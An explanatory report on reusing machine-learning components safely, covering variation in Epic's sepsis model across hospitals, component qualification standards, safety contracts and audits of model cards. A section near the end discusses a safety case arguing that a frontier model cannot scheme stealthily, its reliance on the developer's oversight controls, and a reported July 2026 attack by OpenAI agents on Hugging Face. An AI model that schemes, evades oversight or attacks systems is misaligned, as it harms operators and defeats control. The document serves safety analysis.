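| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. A hospital with many cancer patients will probably also have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, so nine hospitals are too few to tell which of these matters most. Still, AUROC varied so much within this single network that a model validated at C and then installed at A would have gone from moderately useful to barely better than chance.

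### Epic's other prediction tools

Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests of five Epic models:

| Model predicts | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration model performed about as well at other sites as Epic had reported, and the readmission model performed only slightly worse. Models therefore often, but not always, perform much worse at new sites.

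Despite the number of patients, the sepsis estimate has a narrow base. Nine of its eleven results are from the network above, and the other two are from Michigan over overlapping periods. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 test that the estimate leaves out. That test used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83. The result is consistent with sepsis definitions explaining much of the gap, although the hospital was different too.

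For all five models, at least 93% of the variation between results was beyond what chance in sampling patients would produce. This percentage, called I², can be high even when the real differences are modest, because most sites had tens of thousands of patients and chance variation is tiny in samples that large. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 gives a hospital a better idea of what to expect than either I² or the pooled average.

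Publication bias could distort the averages in either direction. Patel and colleagues worry that unfavourable results are less likely to be published, which would make the pooled figures too high. But a hospital that finds that a well-known model performs as claimed may see little reason to write a paper about it, which would make the figures too low.

A threshold can also produce very different error rates in another group of patients. Among adults aged 65 or over, the end-of-life model with a threshold of 45 flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who did not. Among patients with metastatic cancer, the same threshold flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who did not.

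### Version 2, trained again at each hospital

Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a collection of decision trees instead of a weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, directly after each had switched to it:

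| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest share of correct flags, because sepsis was rarest there. The thresholds varied even more than the accuracy. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At that threshold, the model would flag fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. It would flag at least 60% at the other three sites, but with more alerts than at the thresholds in the table.

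All four health systems had trained version 2 on their own past patients before using it, so they reused a training procedure rather than a fixed model. Dutta and colleagues describe this process at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. Epic supplied the model's structure, list of inputs and training settings. Hospital staff then matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, where Epic recommends at least 35,000.

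Emory's AUROC of 0.90 is for a model that no other hospital has. It is evidence that the procedure can produce a good model, but another hospital might have less data, or data that is messier or wrongly matched to the model's inputs. A hospital that uses the procedure also takes over part of the supplier's job, including the testing.

Version 2 beat version 1 at all four sites on the same patients, but this doesn't show that local training caused the improvement. The algorithm also changed, and Wong and colleagues had no copy of version 2 without local training for comparison. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested version 2 without local training at three other hospitals in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the locally trained models. Its patients and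 scoring method were different, so this result doesn't show that local training is useless. A hospital could check whether local training helps at its own site by running the general and local models side by side on the same patients.

### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the sepsis definition. They ran their locally trained model on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians the scores, and compared the same scores with three standard definitions. The last column of the table assumes an alert threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

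| Definition | Typical use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

For the same model and patients, the AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, almost as much as it did between the four health systems. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, while Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, gave the highest share of correct flags, partly because more patients meet it.

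Studies can define an outcome differently even when they use the same name for it. Wong et al. and Tuttle et al. both used Sepsis-3, but the Boston preprint measured organ failure with a shortened score, while the four-system study used the full score.

### Which other patients are in the comparison

The AUROC also depends on which patients without sepsis a study includes. Suppose a model scores a septic patient higher than a non-septic ward patient 70% of the time, and higher than an emergency patient who soon goes home 98% of the time. A study that covers only the ward would report an AUROC of 0.70. If the study added as many of these emergency patients as it has non-septic ward patients, the AUROC would rise to 0.84, although the model would be no better at detecting sepsis on the ward.

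The mix of patients in a study seems to affect AUROC in practice. Dutta and colleagues reported an overall AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of all their patients had gone home from the emergency department without admission. In Wong and colleagues' study, the two health systems with the highest AUROCs also had the shortest stays. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so comparing its AUROC of 0.63 for version 1 with Michigan's later 0.82 for version 2 would exaggerate the improvement.

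Studies also differ in whether they evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. Per-patient studies usually take each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the last eight hours before sepsis, which gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Other researchers got better results from individual predictions, including an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham, so the 0.62 may be partly due to how Tuttle and colleagues averaged over time.

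### Laboratory delays, muted alerts and dark rooms

A hospital's routines can limit the usefulness of a model that predicts well. Epic advises against relying on version 2 of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but 10% at Emory, probably in part because hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood. At a threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases, the model would detect about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

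Many hospitals let staff mute alerts to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

Equipment and surroundings caused much of the trouble in an older imaging case. Google had developed a model that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as specialists did. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room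 they could darken, so patients' pupils were often too small for a clear picture. Patients whose images were rejected could have to travel to a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections added delays.

Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but a clinic can't predict from a model's accuracy on good photographs how often it will get no answer. The model itself could do well in Thailand. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) tested it with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The model found 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who read the photographs, and its specificity was about the same as theirs.

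### When treatment changes the outcome being predicted

A model in live use can also influence the outcomes used to evaluate it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if a clinician has ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed at their previous levels and all four health systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

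Silent running avoids this problem, but treatment can still come before the prediction. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance for version 2 under Sepsis-3 when they took blood cultures or antibiotics as the sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis and counted only earlier predictions. But when they counted only scores before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores before the earliest of the three orders. Version 2 seems to depend much less on clinicians' actions than version 1, but how much less varies with the site and with the order that researchers treat as the first sign of recognition.

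Silent running also can't show whether alerts help patients. The 2023 study that used diagnosis codes reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after version 1 alerts began. Dutta and colleagues caution that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. Suppose that before the alerts, 20 of 100 patients recorded as septic die. If staff then also record 50 patients with milder sepsis, two of whom die, the death rate falls from 20% to about 15% even if the alerts save no one.

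Some sepsis cases are never counted. If doctors do not suspect sepsis and the model does not flag it, nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 the patient counts as a correct negative. To find these patients, doctors would have to review the records of people who were not treated for sepsis.

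## How safety engineers qualify a component before its system is known

Epic developed its first sepsis model at three health systems, then sold it to hundreds of hospitals it had not studied. Makers of brake controllers and railway signals likewise often finish a design before they know every system that will use it. They usually handle this through out-of-context qualification, in which the supplier assumes a plausible host system, qualifies the component for it and publishes the assumptions. The integrator then compares those assumptions with the real system.

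### Qualifying against an assumed system

Suppose the supplier of the person detector wants to sell it for small vehicles in general. The numbers here are again invented. The supplier first assumes a host vehicle that drives at up to 15 km/h, brakes at 3 m/s² or more, and begins braking within 0.3 seconds of an image. It also assumes that the camera is between 0.8 and 1.5 m above the ground and that the vehicle works in daylight or under street lamps.

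Next, the supplier derives a requirement. At 15 km/h, the vehicle travels 1.25 m before the brakes act and 2.9 m while braking, about 4.1 m in total. The supplier adds a margin and requires the detector to find people up to 6 m away. It tests the detector against that requirement under the assumed conditions and publishes the assumptions with the results. The assumptions include the braking figure. It doesn't appear in any test image, but the 6 m requirement depends on it.

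The integrator of the freight-yard truck then goes through the list:

| Assumption | Truck | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed up to 15 km/h | 25 km/h | Limit the speed, or test at longer distances |
| Braking at 3 m/s² or better | 3 m/s² with a load | None needed |
| Camera at 0.8 to 1.5 m | 2.5 m | Lower the camera, or repeat the tests at 2.5 m |
| Daylight or street lamps | Half of night work is unlit | Light those areas, or keep the truck out |
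| Brakes act within 0.3 s | 0.3 s | None needed |

At 25 km/h the truck needs about 10.1 m to stop, so a detector that finds people only at 6 m finds them too late. The integrator can change the truck, ask for the detector to be changed or retested, or show that a difference from the assumed conditions does no harm. Fixing one difference can make another assumption false. For instance, if the camera is mounted lower, the truck's own bodywork might block its view.

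Checking an assumption without physical tests may not be enough. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 formal requirements. The requirements had appeared satisfactory in simulation, but trials on a physical test rig exposed hardware limitations that the simulation had not shown.

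### Forms in four industries

| Standard or guidance | Industry | What it provides for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Safety element out of context |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Safety manual |
| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | Safety-related application conditions |
| FAA AC 20-148 | Aircraft software | Reusable software component |

ISO 26262 comes closest to the procedure above. The supplier of a safety element out of context assumes the safety requirements that a future vehicle will place on it, and the carmaker must establish that these assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, the carmaker analyses the effect of the difference and decides whether to accept it, change the vehicle's design or have the element changed.

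IEC 61508 focuses on the safety manual that a supplier provides when claiming that an item complies with the standard. The manual contains the information an integrator needs to build the item into a compliant system.

Railway engineers use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under EN 50129, a generic product, a type of application and a specific installation can each have their own safety case. The product's safety case lists the conditions its users must meet. Whoever writes the next safety case has to show that the system meets each condition or pass the condition on, so every condition should end up with somebody responsible for it.

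The FAA, the American aviation regulator, can accept a software component as part of a certification project for a real system, under its 2004 advisory circular AC 20-148. The developer can then claim credit for some of the same evidence in later projects, while the integrator completes the work that depends on the new aircraft.

Each of these forms has a place for the kind of limitation that the Ariane 5 inquiry board wanted suppliers to declare.

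### Safety contracts

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the agreement between supplier and integrator as a logical condition:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Here A is the set of assumptions, M(i) is the component's output for input i, and G is the guarantee. If an input violates A, the contract places no requirement on the output. The supplier can make the contract easier to satisfy by narrowing A to allow fewer inputs, but then fewer systems can use the component.

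For some conventional components, engineers can establish such a contract completely. A converter that reads a 16-bit temperature signal has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. A computer can't check every possible input to a component that reads high-definition video, because a single frame contains more than 6 million numbers. Mathematical proof can cover untested inputs, but it requires a precise statement of A and G, and nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a person. Burton says that a complete specification of the correct outputs is infeasible for all but the most trivial learned components.

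Proofs about neural networks do exist for narrower properties. A typical one shows that no small change to a given test image will alter the network's answer. According to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, these methods can't yet handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications. Even a successful proof covers only images very similar to the ones chosen for testing.

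Suppliers of learned components therefore usually have to settle for a statistical contract:

probability that G holds, given that A holds ≥ acceptance level

The probability depends on how often each input occurs in use. Testers estimate it by counting failures among test inputs that meet A. This count weights every test input equally, so Burton advises choosing inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the target conditions. He adds that nobody can describe this distribution perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

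A statistical contract is harder to reuse than a logical one because its guarantee can depend on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the contract's assumptions allow both daylight and lit streets at night, and the detector finds 99.9% of people by day and 95% at night. With the supplier's test mix of 98% day and 2% night, it finds 99.8% of people overall. With 60% day and 40% night, it finds 97.9%. If the acceptance level is 99.5%, the detector satisfies the contract with the first mix and violates it with the second, although every image in both meets the assumptions. The supplier therefore has to include the mix of conditions in the assumptions or give a separate guarantee for each condition.

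### A separate guarantee for each situation

*CUBICS* takes the second approach. It keeps a separate record for each situation in the operational design domain (ODD), such as fog at dawn or dusk. If a detector has found r people in a situation and missed s, then:

estimated share found = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which matters only when there is little real evidence. The uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates.

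The researchers trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and evaluated it on images held back from training. These are some of their results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
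| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Fog at dawn or dusk was so rare that the poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure. But 22 people are too few for a reliable estimate. Finding 5 of them is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and the range could be wider if several were in the same pictures. An integrator could reasonably conclude that nobody should rely on this detector in fog without further tests.

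Weighting the situations by how often they occurred gives the same overall estimate of 0.653, with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. The separate estimates for each situation are more useful for reuse, because an integrator can reweight them by how often each situation occurs at the new site. This works only if the rate within each situation stays the same there. The evaluation didn't test this, since the training and test images came from the same collection.

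*CUBICS* also describes how to add evidence during operation when the situation is uncertain. If the estimated probability of rain is 80%, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. In a simulation with eight situations, the estimated failure rates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. But the simulation included no uncertainty about the current situation, so it did not test fractional counting.

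Misidentifying the situation could be a serious problem for rare conditions. The researchers deliberately assigned some clear-day results to other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly reduce the benefit of separate guarantees and don't produce falsely precise ones. Their own formulas suggest otherwise for fog. If just 1% of the clear-day results (about 28 people found and 15 missed) ended up in the fog record, the fog estimate would double to 0.51 and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03, making the record look better and more certain than it should.

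The method is also meant to work for a chain of components. The detector's guarantee, for example, would support the assumptions of the software that plans the vehicle's path. So far, the researchers have tried the method only on single components.

### Operating conditions in guidance for AI

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a detector can miss someone in fog without malfunctioning. Another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers components whose performance is insufficient for some situation, and Burton notes that it requires numerical acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, builds on both standards. Developers who follow it use the vehicle's operating conditions to describe the inputs that the AI system has to handle, then derive safety and data requirements from that description.

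EASA's 2024 concept paper on AI takes a similar approach for aviation. An applicant lists the parameters of the learned component's operational design domain (ODD), traces them to the operating conditions of the whole system, and shows that the data cover them. A reused component already has an ODD, so the integrator has to check whether it includes all the conditions the component will meet in the new aircraft.

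The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for aviation products that contain AI. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone citing it in a contract should check with either body whether a final version has been published.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues describe, starts from a known system. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claims, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. The first stage requires a description of the real system, its environment and its safety requirements, because Paterson and colleagues hold that engineers can make safety claims only in the context of a particular system. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, likewise treats the safety of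 a learned component as meaningful only within the wider system.

Paterson and colleagues' example of a stop-sign detector illustrates why. They begin with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop. This leads to three requirements:

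- the detector must find a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames
- it must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames
- it must place signs within 1.2 m of their true position

Whether the 1% false-alarm limit is strict enough depends on the host system. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false stop-sign detections per minute. That may be harmless if the car's decision software waits for several frames to agree, but it would be intolerable in a car that brakes after a single detection.

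The 95% figure also doesn't specify how the misses are distributed. The detector could miss an occasional frame of every sign, or every frame of one sign in twenty. The average would be about the same, but in the second case the car would drive through some junctions without stopping. Burton therefore suggests that a guarantee may need to limit the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate.

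Paterson and colleagues then translate the three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 that must hold in rain, fog, glare and other listed conditions. A second integrator who received only this score could not work out the stopping distance or frame rate it was based on.

Out-of-context qualification is compatible with this view if the supplier claims only how the detector performs, such as how often it finds people at 6 m under given conditions. Only the integrator can judge whether that performance is safe, because safety depends on what the truck does after a miss. The supplier would be claiming too much if it called the detector safe based on an assumed system.

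The deployment stage of AMLAS includes a step much like the integrator's check of assumptions. Engineers log what the component needs from its hardware, sensors and software libraries, and the inputs they expect in operation, then compare the log with the actual system. In the stop-sign example, the computer is the one they planned for, but it needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the engineers rerun the verification tests on that computer.

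### Conditions that nobody listed

A common objection to all of these methods is that nobody can list every relevant assumption about an open environment such as a public road. Paterson and colleagues accept that a complete description is particularly challenging. They also mention a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its engineers had followed AMLAS, but a hazard they had not identified during design emerged once the tool was in use: it could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue.

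In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) make a more radical objection, arguing that a description in human terms, such as rain and road layout, differs fundamentally from the conditions under which a network works, which depend on patterns in arrays of numbers. Fog may be hard for a person but easy for the network, and the network may misclassify a mural as a bus. Adding more conditions to the description would fill a few gaps without removing the mismatch, and it could give engineers false confidence.

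Ryan and McDermid propose investigating the trained network to find out where it works, then designing safeguards and alarms for the gaps. Engineers would train the network further only if a gap was serious and they had no more effective way to deal with it. Ryan and McDermid admit they don't know how feasible this is. Much of the difficulty is in translating what a network has learned into real-world terms a safety engineer can use.

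The usual response is to treat the list of assumptions as provisional and check it during operation. Picardi and colleagues identify the conditions in the safety argument that would invalidate it if they changed, and create a monitor for each. For instance, if engineers trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, a monitor should detect other voices. Such monitors can't detect when an unlisted assumption fails.

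For unlisted conditions, Picardi and colleagues suggest watching for events that tend to precede accidents, such as frequent emergency stops. A rise in emergency stops could reveal a problem whose cause nobody had predicted. But a truck that fails to detect a person makes no emergency stop, so the yard would also need a way to record near misses that people notice.

A published list can't guarantee safety, as the objection shows, but it should still include known limits. Even a rough human description can be enough to rule out a use. The truck's integrator doesn't need to know how the detector represents images to see that the supplier never tested a camera at 2.5 m.

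### After retraining

If a monitor shows that conditions have changed, the integrator may want to retrain the component. Picardi and colleagues say that current practice would then require a completely new assessment, even though the change in the data may be small. They propose transfer assurance, in which engineers keep the parts of the safety case that the change doesn't affect and redo only the rest.

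The idea comes from transfer learning, which retrains only some layers of a network and keeps the others fixed. Engineers first assess how the change affects the safety case. They may find that an operating restriction is enough and the model can stay as it is. If they retrain it, they choose a method that also limits how much of the safety case they have to redo, and they update the monitors to match the new assumptions.

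The proposal seems strongest for evidence about data. If the old training images stay in use, engineers don't need to check their labels again. They do need to repeat the tests, because the network's output depends on the new layers as well as the old ones. But rerunning an existing test set takes much less work than collecting a new one.

Picardi and colleagues had not worked out a method for partly reassessing such a model. They also knew of no guidance on when to collect more data, relabel existing data or restrict the component's use.

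### Reusing the safety case for a frontier model

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to examine whether a customer could reuse the safety case of a general-purpose language model. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers.

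Barrett and colleagues started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. The team gives three reasons why RobotCorp could not rely on this case.

One was that the claim applied to deployment inside Google and assumed Google's arrangements for supervising the model, which RobotCorp did not have. As they write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". In their view, the argument depended on the controls around the model, though it was supposed to rest on what the model was unable to do.

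The harm thresholds also differed. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A $500 million loss would be 50 times RobotCorp's limit but would not contradict Google DeepMind's claim.

The remaining reason was that the case was unsound even for its original purpose, because its developers and outside reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved. One objection was that tools, memory and accumulated context might make the model capable of stealth that the tests had not measured. This concern is reasonable, because the harness affected GPT-6 Astra's scores.

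The team could not make a convincing case for using the model throughout the company, as originally planned, so it restricted the plan to a coding agent for product development and added checks on the generated code and safeguards in the robots. RobotCorp now had to decide only whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence for a later deployment. The draft safety claim covered only three months, and any new version of the model would need revalidation before it could add code to the product.

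This was a small role-playing exercise about one safety case, so it can't show how often such reuse would fail. One of the exercise's authors had also led an earlier critical review of that case. Google DeepMind had written the case for its own deployments, so its poor fit for a customer is unsurprising. But the different harm limits and the reliance on Google's supervision would be obstacles for a real company too.

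Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers of frontier models should supply component safety justifications, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. They cite ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and EN 50129 as precedents. Developers would state how they assume the model will be used, what integrators must do, and how the model can fail or be attacked. They would also publish capability tests in a form that helps integrators judge what their controls must withstand. The results would apply to an identified configuration, so integrators could tell when an update had made them obsolete.

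They doubt that developers can keep arguing that their most capable models cannot cause harm, citing the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Without that argument, justifications would have to depend more on controls, which the customer operates.

A general-purpose model also has too many uses for its developer to assume a single host system. The developer could start with a few common ones, such as a coding agent whose changes are all reviewed by a person before they enter the product. RobotCorp would then have to confirm that its engineers review every change and can keep up with the amount of code the agent produces.

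## Studies of existing documentation and the duties set by law

Barrett and colleagues want developers to write safety justifications for the companies that build on their models. Most developers today publish a much simpler document, the model card.

### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short description of a trained model and how its developers tested it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and others, 2019) proposed the format. Its outline covers the model's details, intended use, metrics, evaluation and training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Under intended use, developers also list out-of-scope uses. Another heading, "factors", covers whatever may change performance, including the people the model is applied to, the instrument that captured the input and the environment. A supplier who followed the outline closely would therefore report the person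 detector's results by camera and by lighting.

Datasheets do a similar job for datasets. Gebru and others borrowed the idea from electronics, where parts come with data sheets. "Datasheets for Datasets" lists questions for a dataset's creators about why and how they collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. The truck's integrator could learn from a good datasheet that the annotators had ignored people sitting in vehicles.

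Neither format requires a developer to run a particular test or state a limit as a number, so a card can include every heading and still be of little help to an integrator.

### What developers put in their cards

One of the largest audits is already several years old. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a popular public site for sharing models, as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most people who downloaded a model could at least read something about it. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

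| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Counting sections overstates how much the cards document. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections presented recognisable results, or about 4% of all cards, though some developers may have put results under another heading. The results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide a weakness such as the one *CUBICS* found in fog. Among cards with a section on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for and 8.1% described uses to avoid.

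Some limitations sections were more useful to integrators than others. One developer warned that a summarising model might leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments), a limit that an integrator can compare with the length of its documents. Another wrote that a model might not generalise well to every use, which is too vague for an integrator to check.

More recent audits report higher figures, though they don't establish that cards have improved. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in about 60%. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few discussed them in any depth. The increase from 15% to 90% for evaluation is probably due in large part to differences in method. Mamirov and colleagues counted any mention in a small sample of varied models,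 whereas Liang and colleagues looked for an evaluation section in every card on the site.

Mamirov and colleagues also found usage information under 97 different headings. A person reading one card can cope with that, but it is a nuisance for an integrator comparing twenty candidates and makes automatic checking unreliable.

An AI bill of materials is one attempt to solve this problem. It is a machine-readable inventory of details such as a model's identity, datasets, licences and limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The fields that the file format requires were always complete, but those for limitations and responsible use were sparse or empty. Some of these gaps may exist because the tool failed to extract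 information that developers had written in ordinary prose.

Popular datasets are also much more likely to be documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,433 dataset cards in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

Completeness scores also need careful interpretation. Mamirov and colleagues gave 50 models scores out of 100 by having three language models judge whether public documents covered each item in detail, in passing or not at all. Some of the largest developers scored about 80, and smaller ones between 40 and 65. The scheme gives 3 points for out-of-scope uses and has no item for operating conditions, so a developer could score 97 without naming any use to avoid. It gives most weight to safety tests that interest regulators, such as resistance to attempts to bypass a model's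 safeguards. That is reasonable for the scheme's purpose, but an integrator would need different weights.

Software can now write model cards too, judging by the title of *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). This could help gather facts scattered across papers and code, but it won't help the truck's integrator if the supplier never tested the detector at night from 2.5 m.

### Public summaries of medical devices

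Public documentation of AI medical devices also often omits basic facts about testing, even though a regulator reviews the devices before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most devices it allows on the market. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices. Only 41 gave the number of test sites, and of those devices, four were tested at one site and eight at two. Fifty-nine summaries omitted the number of patients or images in the test, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

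A larger review, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), found similar gaps in what makers report about the people in their tests. Of the summaries for the 692 devices it covered, 3.6% gave the test subjects' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give their ages.

These gaps don't prove that the testing was poor, because the FDA may have seen more in the confidential applications. But a hospital choosing a device doesn't see those. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 within a single hospital network, so a hospital has good reason to ask how many sites a maker tested its device at and what kind of patients those sites treat. For an imaging model, it should also ask which scanners or cameras produced the test images, because D'Amour and colleagues' otherwise identical models varied so much on an unfamiliar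 camera.

### Whether people who reuse models rely on the documents

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. They found that it helps to know a model's provenance, reproducibility and portability, but that documentation could omit information or claim performance that differed from what the model achieved. They then confirmed both problems with measurements on the site. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common any practice is. Still, if claimed scores are unreliable, a sensible engineer will treat a model card as a reason to try the model and then test it.

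Liang and colleagues tested whether cards affect behaviour. They picked 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them, taking about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models left alone. Downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 47%. Downloads of the 26 models in the other batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the untouched models. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in that batch.

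Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence of safe reuse, because a good card should lead some people, including the truck's integrator, to decide against using the model. The experiment also couldn't detect whether the people who downloaded a model chose a more suitable one.

An experiment on datasheets comes closer to measuring judgement. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, its setting was artificial, and the datasheet was close at hand. It also measured whether engineers notice ethical problems, which is different from noticing that a component's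 tests don't cover a new use.

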